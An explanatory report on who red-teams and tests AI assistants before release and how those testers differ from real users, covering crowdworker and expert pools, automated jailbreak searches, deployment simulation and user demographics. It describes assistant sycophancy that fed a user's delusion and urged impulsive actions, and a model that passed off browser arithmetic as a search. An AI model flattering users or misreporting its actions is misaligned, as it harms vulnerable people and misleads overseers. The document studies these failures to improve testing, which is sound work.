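# How well red teams and other testers represent the people who use AI assistants

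## Testing before release, and what it means for testers to represent users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Further training turns those predictions into helpful replies, so a person can ask for something in ordinary words, in a conversation that may last one message or several hundred.

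Developers test new versions of an assistant before releasing them. The tester pool is everyone who takes part, including employees, contractors, crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), outside experts and volunteers. The user population is everyone who uses the assistant after release, including people its terms of service exclude. Testers look for failures, meaning responses or whole conversations that harm the user or others, or that break the developer's own rules. Unlike the user population, the tester pool consists mostly of educated adults in good health. The question is whether testers miss failures because of this difference, and if so which ones.

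### Kinds of testing

Red teaming means trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations in the United States, red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later borrowed the idea and attacked their own side's systems to find weak points, and AI developers borrowed it from them. To attack an assistant, testers mostly write prompts that might draw out, for example, dangerous instructions, abuse or private data.

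An internal red team consists of the developer's own staff, who can start early and work with material the company keeps secret. An external red team consists of people from outside the company. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for using outsiders: they discover new risks, they stress-test safeguards, they know things the staff may not (about medicine, or the politics of a region), and their independence makes the results easier to trust. For instance, red teamers who tried GPT-4o's speech mode found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

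Crowdworkers supply numbers more than expertise. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, recount how Anthropic early on recruited several hundred crowdworkers, gave them no training, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same people also acted as raters, a term for anyone who judges whether a reply is harmful, whether or not they wrote the prompt. Public red teaming relies on volunteers, and more than 2,000 took part at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, expect members of the public to find failures that experts would not anticipate, for example in particular cultures or languages.

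Automated testing takes two forms. A benchmark, or offline evaluation, is a fixed list of prompts with a scoring rule, which the developer can rerun on every version to see whether a known fault has come back. In automated red teaming, a second AI model writes the attacks, in far greater numbers than people could. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI combined this with human work for the image generator DALL-E 3, using prompts from human red teamers as seeds from which GPT-4 produced more. This method adds variations on attacks the human testers have already thought of, but it helps much less in finding attacks that none of them thought of.

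Ordinary-use testing means using a system as a sincere user would and recording what goes wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this field testing and ran it alongside red teaming in a pilot. Red teamers had to make a meal-planning assistant produce recipes with allergens or other prohibited ingredients. Field testers had to plan a meal that suited their own diet and continue until they felt they had the information they needed. A red teamer's success proves that a failure is possible. NIST hopes to learn from field tests with several thousand people "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm.

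Developers also run A/B tests, in which a small share of real users get the new version and the developer compares the results with those for the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use as the measures. These tests mainly show whether people like a version. By the same account, OpenAI at that time reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, so a routine update could reach an A/B test without being red teamed.

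### Two meanings of "represent"

People who ask for a "representative" tester pool may mean either of two things. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish a sample that reflects a population's proportions from one that covers the population by including some of every kind, regardless of their numbers. In testing, the first is a proportionate sample, in which each group has the same share of the pool as it has of the users. The second usually requires a targeted sample, in which chosen groups have a larger share of the pool than of the users.

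An invented example shows why one pool of testers can hardly both find a small group's failures reliably and show how often they occur among all users. Suppose that a failure occurs only in conversations with one group of users, called its affected group. The group makes up one user in 200, the failure occurs in a tenth of its conversations, and all users talk to the assistant equally often. The failure then occurs in 1 conversation in 2,000. A proportionate pool of 200 testers, with one conversation each, contains one member of the group and has a 90% chance of missing the failure. If 50 of the 200 testers come from the group instead, they will almost certainly find the failure, about five times on average, but five failures in 200 conversations is fifty times the true rate.

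Survey statisticians can correct for this. Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a survey may give people unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows those chances and weights the answers to match. With weights, the 50 testers would count for half a percent of users and the estimate would be about right. This is seldom possible with red teams, because developers pick the members by hand or take volunteers, so nobody knows what chance a given person had of being selected. A tester who is trying to cause a failure will also cause it more often than a sincere user does, by an unknown factor.

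OpenAI can estimate how common failures are without recruiting testers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then counts the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is good, but some errors are much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later counted 35.2. Even with about 1.3 million conversations, the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies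 on red teaming and other targeted tests for that.

Coverage is also difficult because someone must decide which traits to cover. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Borges in which the founders of a congress for all humanity cannot settle whether one delegate represents cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards. A recruiter who selects testers by continent and age can include every group and still leave out people who have hardly slept for a week.

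### From the pool to a recorded failure

In an invented case, a warehouse clerk has slept about three hours a night for nine nights. He asks an assistant about delivery codes that keep repeating at work, and it offers some playful interpretations. A few nights later, he asks what the codes mean for him in particular. The assistant, which can draw on the earlier conversations, stays warm, praises his insight, and ends up helping him write to his family about the special mission he believes he has been chosen for. The assistant has fed a delusion across four hundred messages, none of which breaks a rule on its own.

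To catch this before release, the developer first needs someone like the clerk among its testers. Ahmad and colleagues give examples of what to vary in a red team, including professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages, but not health or state of mind. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give feedback. This would widen the pool of testers, but a man with a mission is unlikely to sign up. The developer will probably have to use a person or program to play the part of such a user.

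The stand-in has to think of trying this. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that the field usually pictures a threat as a malicious actor or an unexpected query, and that practitioners tend to overlook who the user is and what kind of interaction is taking place. The clerk is not attacking anything. A red teamer testing how the assistant handles delusions might well type, in a single message, that he is the messiah and wants help spreading the word. The assistant would gently suggest that he talk to someone, and the tester would record a pass.

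Testers also differ from users in how long they spend with the assistant and in their state of mind. A tester works in the afternoon, rested, and perhaps on a new account with no history. That history can matter, because OpenAI has seen cases in which an assistant's memory of the user made sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) worse. The tester also does not want the mission to be real, so he does not continue past the assistant's first doubts as the clerk would. Replaying real conversations helps only partly. If the sample includes the clerk's conversation with the old model, the new model receives it up to some point and writes one reply, which a grader can judge. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so a belief that only the new model would have encouraged cannot form. In what they call preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from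 simulating several turns. Schwartz and colleagues want field tests to run over days or weeks, so that evaluators can watch people adapt to the system.

Even if a test covers the whole conversation, somebody still has to notice that it went wrong, although each reply, taken alone, is kind. A person who has been through a manic episode might recognise the pattern from lived experience, and a psychiatrist might recognise it from professional knowledge. A crowdworker with neither may well rate the assistant as supportive. Raters struggle even with much simpler material. The tasks in NIST's pilot concerned television spoilers, meals and travel, yet before the raters' judgements were calibrated, 111 of 741 answers to the question of whether the application had violated its rules were "unable to determine".

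The last step is to combine the judgements, as OpenAI had to do before it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations had looked good and users in the A/B test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results, began withdrawing the update three days later, and conceded that it had made the wrong call. The clerk would have clicked thumbs up if he had been in that A/B test. The test represented users better than any other check, because its participants were users, but its result was misleading because it measured approval. How much it helps to recruit people like the clerk therefore depends on the later steps.

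### Skill instead of likeness

The purpose of a red team may be to imitate attackers rather than to represent users. The Americans who played the Soviet side in Cold War simulations needed to know how the Soviet Union might act, but they did not need to be Soviet citizens. People who attack AI systems are few, practised and persistent. A random sample of users would contain hardly any of them, and the other users in it would imitate them badly.

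Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supports this view with a calculation. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the test is much more likely to elicit harm from a dangerous model than from a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled campaign succeeds against the dangerous model 90% of the time and against the safe one 10% of the time. One such campaign that finds no harm is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts on which the dangerous model does harm once in a thousand tries and the safe one half as often. This raises the question of what a pool of ordinary users would add, since the replay method can already estimate how common failures are.

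Skilled testers may still miss quite a lot, because their skill helps only with the harms they look for. Gillespie and colleagues point out that users can trigger bad responses by accident as well as on purpose, and the clerk's case has no attacker to imitate. Kaur's reasoning also shows a limit of skilled testing here. A clean result from a campaign that hunts for weapons recipes is almost no evidence about the clerk's kind of failure, because the campaign would almost never produce a conversation like the clerk's, whether the model was dangerous or safe.

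Choosing observers by skill has an old precedent. Chasalow and Levy describe how an American farming magazine in 1862 asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they were unlike other farmers. By the 1920s the estimates had accuracy problems, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. It then had to consider whether those farmers resembled the rest. The parallel with stand-ins is loose, but they have a similar weakness, because a skilled observer who reports on other people's circumstances depends on what he can find out about them.

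The remaining dispute is whether skilled testers can imagine and play the affected users well enough to find failures that arise without an attacker. A direct comparison would largely settle this. Researchers would give the same unreleased model to experienced red teamers and to members of affected groups for equal hours, with proper care for vulnerable testers. Raters would judge the conversations without knowing who held them, and researchers would then check which of the failures that emerged after release each pool had found. If the red teamers had found nearly all of them, including those that affect only small groups, recruiting testers who resemble users would not be worth the expense. If the other pool kept finding failures that the red teamers missed, the argument against recruiting such testers would apply mainly to testing for attacks.

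Developers could also review known failures to find the step at which each one got through. The GPT-4o update would partly support the objectors, because testers whom OpenAI had picked for their experience sensed that something was off, while real users' clicks showed no sign of a problem. The failure got through when OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the click data.

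## Who tests AI assistants before release

Developers publish far more about their tests than about the testers. The most detailed account of a tester pool is four years old and describes crowdworkers whom Anthropic told to make its AI behave badly.

### Crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a red team of 324 workers, all in the United States. Anthropic found 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a freelance hiring site. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, about California's minimum wage. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour.

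Anthropic asked the workers to fill in a short survey with US census categories, and 115 did. None was between 18 and 24, and only two were 65 or over. About half were women. About two thirds (66% in the paper's text, 64% in its table) had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population. White respondents made up 79% according to the text and 82% according to the table. Of the 115, 106 (92%) reported no disability, four reported difficulty walking, and none reported difficulty hearing. No category was specifically for mental illness, so a worker in crisis would have appeared under "cognitive difficulty" or "other", if at all.

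Ganguli and colleagues call white people slightly over-represented, since the census figure was 75.8%. The gap looks larger for Hispanic people, who are roughly a fifth of US residents but account for only one of the 115 answers. The form may explain part of this gap. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, but the workers' answers add up to exactly 115, so each worker seems to have picked only one, and a Hispanic worker may have picked "White".

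The survey covers only about a third of the pool, and the workers who answered may differ from those who did not. Still, the absence of young adults is unlikely to be due to chance. If 5% of the pool were under 25 and were as likely to answer as everyone else, the probability of finding none among the 115 respondents would be 0.95^115, or about 0.3%.

Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether a worker's background affected the attacks they tried or how well these worked. The project's 38,961 attacks would have been an obvious place to look for such an effect. The researchers also did not know the workers' areas of expertise. The survey describes the pool of workers better than it describes who wrote the attacks, because about 50 workers produced some 80% of them and nobody can tell whether those 50 resembled the rest.

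### Invited experts

OpenAI has invited outside red teamers since DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. It engaged more than 50 experts for GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged in that model's 2023 system card (the developer's account of a new model's risks and tests) that the group leaned towards highly educated people and English-speaking Western countries. A year later, it reported that more than 100 people from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, had red teamed GPT-4o.

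The second pool clearly came from a wider range of places, though it may have been just as highly educated. It still had few speakers of some languages. If 100 people each spoke English and one other language, the 44 other languages would have had between two and three speakers each on average. That many speakers could notice that an assistant writes their language badly, but could hardly show how it treats the various kinds of people who speak it. The variety of voices was also useful because GPT-4o could talk. Ahmad and colleagues report that the accents in the red teamers' recordings helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model served different speakers.

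They also describe how OpenAI puts such a group together. The staff start with their open questions about the model and with threat models, which are assumptions about who might cause harm, how, and to whom. Ideally, they attach a starting hypothesis to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Then they look for people who can test it. Testing GPT-4 required people who knew about the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour in AI. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more. The staff usually choose the first areas because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers may then add others.

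This is a sensible way to organise the work, but it makes the choice of testers depend on which problems the staff already suspect. An affected group is considered only after somebody has named it in answer to "to whom". OpenAI's illustrative list of areas consists mostly of subjects such as law, medicine, code and elections. Under violence and self-harm, the question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm. A psychologist can work with that question, but it would not lead a recruiter to look for anyone like the sleepless warehouse clerk, who asks for nothing that a model would obviously have to refuse. Testers may also vary in traits such as age and education, but the choice of subjects comes first.

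### Contractors and company staff

Outsiders know less about the people who test for a living because employers seldom describe them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China, recruited through social networks and introductions from earlier interviewees. Five were red teamers inside technology companies, two worked for outsourcing firms, three were engineers who also did red teaming, and five were university researchers. The other two were a product manager and an outside expert in crisis management.

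Only two of the 17 were women. The 15 people formally interviewed, after two pilot interviews, had an average age of 26, and none was over 35. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The sample is small, comes from one country and was partly recruited through acquaintances, so it cannot represent the profession. It does show that groups of testers can be skewed in different ways, since seven of the 17 were under 25, an age group entirely missing from Anthropic's survey. A developer that used both kinds of worker would cover more ages than either pool does, but would still have no young teenagers and very few old people.

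Several interviewees described red teaming as junior work. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers who defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Who tests for a particular harm may also depend on who will tolerate the work. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her managers, who considered women more "stable", had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained or left.

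The people Ren and colleagues interviewed seldom used research about users when deciding which harms to look for. One outsourcing firm put users on its red teams, but it picked aggressive ones and had them play attackers. A university researcher tried to take the user's perspective himself. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, one tester named people who easily believe others, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. Timing was part of the problem, since eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after the software was built, and four described red teaming that began just before release, which leaves little time to find out who the users are.

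In at least one exception, a tester at an outsourcing firm described a survey that found that older people who once received false information from an AI system, such as a false disaster alert, were unlikely to trust it again. A 26-year-old red teamer could easily have gotten a system to produce such an alert, but without the survey he would have had no particular reason to rate it as worse than any other mistake.

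Developers also learn from their own employees' everyday work. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI simulated how the model would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because use outside differs. This is a form of ordinary-use testing, but the users are software engineers and their colleagues at an AI company.

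Customers with early access form a wider group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model before its release. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for complex work such as coding, research and spreadsheets, so these partners probably tested it mostly at work. They may well have included no one who talks to an assistant about personal matters such as their marriage.

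### What developers disclose in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has a short section on the crowdworkers who compare replies, evaluate safety and attack the model. Anthropic engages them through data work platforms and promises to use only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions, wherever the workers are. The section does not give the workers' number, ages or countries. Anthropic also reports that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside evaluators tested versions of the model and contributed to the launch decision.

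OpenAI is more specific about GPT-6 Astra, but it mostly counts organisations and specialists. Four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI has worked with over several launches, looked for jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI does not mention how many people they assigned or who these people were. It does give exact numbers for the biological tests. To let OpenAI compare the model's scores with theirs, 19 scientists with PhDs answered one set of laboratory questions and 12 answered another. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score should count as alarming, and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on threats. Most of these people helped to design the tests or set the standard for them, and did not look for failures in conversation with the assistant.

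The table compares the descriptions. A dash means that the detail is missing from the passage in which the developer introduces the testers.

| Testers | Number | Background | Age | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in the study by Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | 324, of whom 115 answered the survey | About two thirds with a degree; field of expertise unknown | None aged 18 to 24, two aged 65 or over | United States |
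| OpenAI's experts for GPT-4, 2023 | More than 50 | Leaning towards the highly educated | – | Leaning towards English-speaking Western countries |
| OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 | Outside red teamers with 45 languages between them | – | 29 countries |
| Early-access partners for GPT-5.5, 2026, according to OpenAI | Nearly 200 | – | – | – |
| Jailbreak testers for GPT-6 Astra, 2026, according to OpenAI | Four organisations | Experienced in red teaming OpenAI's models | – | – |
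| Crowdworkers for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026, according to Anthropic | – | Engaged through data work platforms | – | – |

The crowdworkers of 2022 are the only testers in the table whose ages were published, and the only ones whose developer published anything about their health. Companies may have left such details out of later descriptions for reasons other than greater secrecy. Ganguli and colleagues were writing a research paper, where a demographic table is normal, while a system card has to cover subjects as varied as bioweapons and spreadsheet skills. A company that hires another firm to do the testing may also not know the testers' ages. Outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how closely the testers of a 2026 model resemble its users. A developer could change this cheaply by repeating Anthropic's old survey and adding a code that links each answer to the tester's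 attacks without revealing a name.

### Why the pools look as they do

Expertise is the reason developers give most readily. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models grow more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. A crowdworker can recognise an insult, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes a virologist. Anthropic's crowdworkers were more educated than other Americans even though nobody had selected them for education. Developers do select experts for their education, and the difference between testers and users is bound to grow as the questions get more difficult.

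Secrecy is a second reason to limit outside testing. Ahmad and colleagues cite intellectual property and legal limits as reasons to keep some tests inside the company. They also worry that a jailbreak could spread before the developer fixes it, and that testers with their own research or business interests could profit from early access. OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown security flaws, even among its own staff. Few people would want several thousand outside testers to have such a model without its safeguards.

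However, this argument applies much less to failures like the clerk's. Testers looking for those need the finished product with its safeguards on, which the public will get anyway, perhaps a few weeks later. The developer would still reveal the release date and abilities of its next model, which competitors would like to know, but that commercial cost seems considerably smaller than the danger of releasing an unprotected model.

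Testers also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could not complete its planned tests of how well overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Under such pressure, it is natural for developers to return to testers who already know the job. OpenAI values its long relationships with red-teaming organisations because the testers learn its policies and refine their attacks from one launch to the next. But one researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative.

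Developers also have a duty to protect testers, so a careful recruiter often turns away the people whom a failure would hurt most. Red teaming can involve hours of violent or sexual material, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may cause psychological harm, with particular concern for members of marginalised groups. A developer could hardly ask a 14-year-old to spend an afternoon trying to obtain instructions for self-harm, and would have good reason to hesitate over an adult who had recently been suicidal. The youngest age band in Anthropic's survey began at 18. For users under 18, OpenAI tested Astra on difficult examples derived from real conversations.

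Self-selection probably has the same effect. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about sensitive content and encouraged them to choose topics within their own tolerance. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers said they enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. But people who find such material upsetting had good reason to skip the task or stop after one set, so those who remained may be less easily upset than the average user. The practitioners in China had less choice. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and some testers relied on one another.

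Pay and budgets both affect who does the testing. A fixed sum for five conversations pays more per hour to someone who types fast and is used to online tasks than to someone who needs an hour for one conversation. Experts cost much more, and Ahmad and colleagues concede that organisations with smaller budgets may be unable to afford their kind of red teaming at scale. Some of those organisations will presumably use people who already work there, as the team of four interns suggests.

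### How much of the testing people still do

Programs now do much of the attacking. For GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The hours are measured on an A100, a type of AI chip, and a single A100 would have needed about 80 years. The figure for Astra is 200,000 hours, but this doesn't mean that automated testing has declined, because it covers only one part of the effort and leaves out the computing time of the attacking models. OpenAI does not report how many hours the human red teamers worked, so outsiders cannot calculate their share of the testing.

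Programs may already be better than people at finding jailbreaks, though the evidence comes from a comparison that is not quite even. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company then took measures against them. The four outside organisations, which used both human skill and automated methods, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's internal red teaming could often use the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, while the outside testers saw only which stage had blocked them. The outside testers may also have been attacking a system that OpenAI had already repaired.

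Of the 15 practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One tester did use ChatGPT to turn single pieces of misinformation into many variants, and his team adopted the method. The interviews predate the models of 2026 and took place mostly outside the largest laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what a leading developer can automate today. They do suggest that smaller companies may depend on human testers for longer.

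Developers have also begun using programs to simulate users who are not attacking the model. To test Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI ran long conversations between the model and simulated users, who reacted to what it wrote. When a simulation replaces a human tester, how well the test represents real users depends on who designed the simulation and what material they based it on.

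OpenAI builds many of its tests from users' conversations with earlier models, favoring those in which the models replied badly. A teenager or a person in crisis can therefore contribute to testing without joining a tester pool. This selection also has gaps. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy with conversations in which users flagged a mistake, which leaves out mistakes that users believed.

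## Who uses AI assistants

OpenAI publishes much more about its users than about its testers. By August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company regularly releases figures on users' ages, their languages and what they use ChatGPT for. These figures cover only adults, so most of what outsiders know about younger users comes from surveys.

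### Age, gender, country and language

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and used an AI classifier to sort the messages, so no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, when their data ended, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Among users who had given their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

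Users have become older since then. OpenAI now updates such figures in a dataset called Signals, whose October release runs to September 2026 (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found from the underlying files that adults aged 18 to 24 sent 30.6% of messages in September. Comparing this with the earlier 46% overstates the drop, partly because the 46% included 25-year-olds. Within Signals, the share sent by 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% in July 2024. People aged 65 and over tripled their share to 2.7%, but the youngest adults still send about eleven times as many messages.

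The trend differs between countries. OpenAI reported in August that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over had risen by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send more messages than any other age group, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*.

The age figures are shares of messages, so a student who sends 60 messages a week counts as much as 60 pensioners who send one each. Counting messages is the right way for developers to estimate how often a failure will occur, but it can mislead them about how many people a failure could hurt.

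Users have changed most clearly in gender. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Rijo gives a figure of 51.8% for September 2026, but as a share of messages rather than users. About half of the crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's 2022 survey were women, so at least one tester pool had roughly the same gender balance as today's users. The balance varies widely by country, with typically feminine names much more common in Brazil and Colombia, and typically masculine names much more common in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

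Use is also spreading to poorer countries. In May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Growth rates don't show where most users live, because the number of users in a country can grow very fast and still be small. OpenAI's ranking of countries doesn't show this either, because it uses messages per person.

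By June 2026, more than half of active adult users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained share fastest among languages with at least a million active users. OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o could easily have included no speakers of these three languages.

### What people use assistants for

Most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with work. Chatterji and colleagues found that their share rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. OpenAI has since enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. In the new series, the share rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Because the two series differ, the lower recent figure does not mean that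 people went back to using ChatGPT for work.

The classifier decides whether a message is "likely part of work". OpenAI's published instructions for it give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The label is a poor indicator of how sensitive a conversation is. The warehouse clerk's first question, about delivery codes that kept repeating, would probably have counted as work.

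Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026. Writing made up 21.4%, and programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up 4.6%. On the free plan, about three quarters of messages were unrelated to work.

Other assistants have a different mix of uses. beSpacific's *OpenAI just released its biggest study on ChatGPT's users* cites Anthropic's figures from September 2025, in which coding accounted for 36% of Claude use and education for 12.4%. The comparison with ChatGPT is rough because the figures are a year apart and Signals leaves out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Still, a developer that recruited testers in proportion to another company's users could easily end up with testers who don't represent its own.

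Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves, in categories that the companies chose. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations, the latest from February 2026. Personal matters accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. When the researchers had a program group the conversations without OpenAI's categories, they found uses that are not visible in those categories, such as religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category, for example, can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

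The researchers also found that conversations in which people express themselves, without asking for information or a task, grew over three years from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. OpenAI's corresponding figure in 2025 was 11%, but as a share of messages rather than conversations.

The participants do not represent their countries. Two thirds were men, the median age ran from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and all of them did paid online tasks through a platform called Clickworker. Some of the people who test assistants are also crowdworkers, which makes the study unusually relevant to testing. It suggests that crowdworkers' own use of an assistant is mostly personal and often expressive. Someone paid to make an assistant misbehave may also ask it about a rash or a marriage in their own time. Developers could learn from this personal use without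 recruiting anyone new.

### People missing from the usage data

Signals covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. A 15-year-old who claims to be 19 therefore appears as a young adult, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the messages in the youngest band come from such users. The age shares exclude users who have given no age. The 2025 study also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* points out.

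OpenAI also leaves out business accounts, deleted accounts and users who have not allowed it to train on their data. Without business accounts, the figures understate use for work. The effect of the other two exclusions is harder to judge. People who discuss their health or their marriage may be more likely to refuse to let OpenAI train on their data, in which case Signals understates private use, but this is a guess.

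OpenAI's gender figures are based on users' first names. OpenAI counts a name as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of the people with that name are of that gender, and it excludes users with other names. The method works better in some countries than in others, and OpenAI omits a country from its comparison by gender when it cannot classify at least half of the active users' names. The method also cannot identify users who are neither men nor women.

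To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to the figures and withholds any based on 100 or fewer messages. The noise has little effect on a global share based on a million messages, but small groups can disappear from the data, as they can from a proportionate sample of testers. The published breakdowns do not cover education or health. However, Chatterji and colleagues report that educated users in well-paid professions use ChatGPT more for work, which suggests that testers drawn from these professions would overrepresent work use even if their ages and countries matched those of users.

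### Children and teenagers

Many minors use AI assistants. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from 25 September to 9 October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Scientific American reported that ChatGPT was the most popular, with 59% of the teenagers using it.

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, included younger children. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for the report between 18 and 26 March 2026. It found that 86% had used AI, but the definition shown to the children included the summaries that search engines display unasked. The share who had used chatbots was 67%, and it rose with age from 58% among those aged 9 to 12 to 77% among those aged 16 and 17.

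A second survey by the same organisation, of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, gives a lower figure for the youngest. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. This is below the first survey's 58% even though it also counts companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance), probably because the surveys differed in wording or sampling. By either count, millions of American children have used products whose terms usually require them to be at least 13. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports from the second survey that nearly three quarters had used one by age 13.

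It is less clear how many young people turn to chatbots for comfort. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which draws on the 2025 survey, reports that 12% of teenagers said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media found in March that 37% of the children who used AI, or about 32% of all the children surveyed, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. "Discussing feelings" is broader than "emotional support", and the question covered any kind of AI, not only chatbots. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives a figure of four in five teenagers, but this combines emotional support with schoolwork, so it is not an estimate of either.

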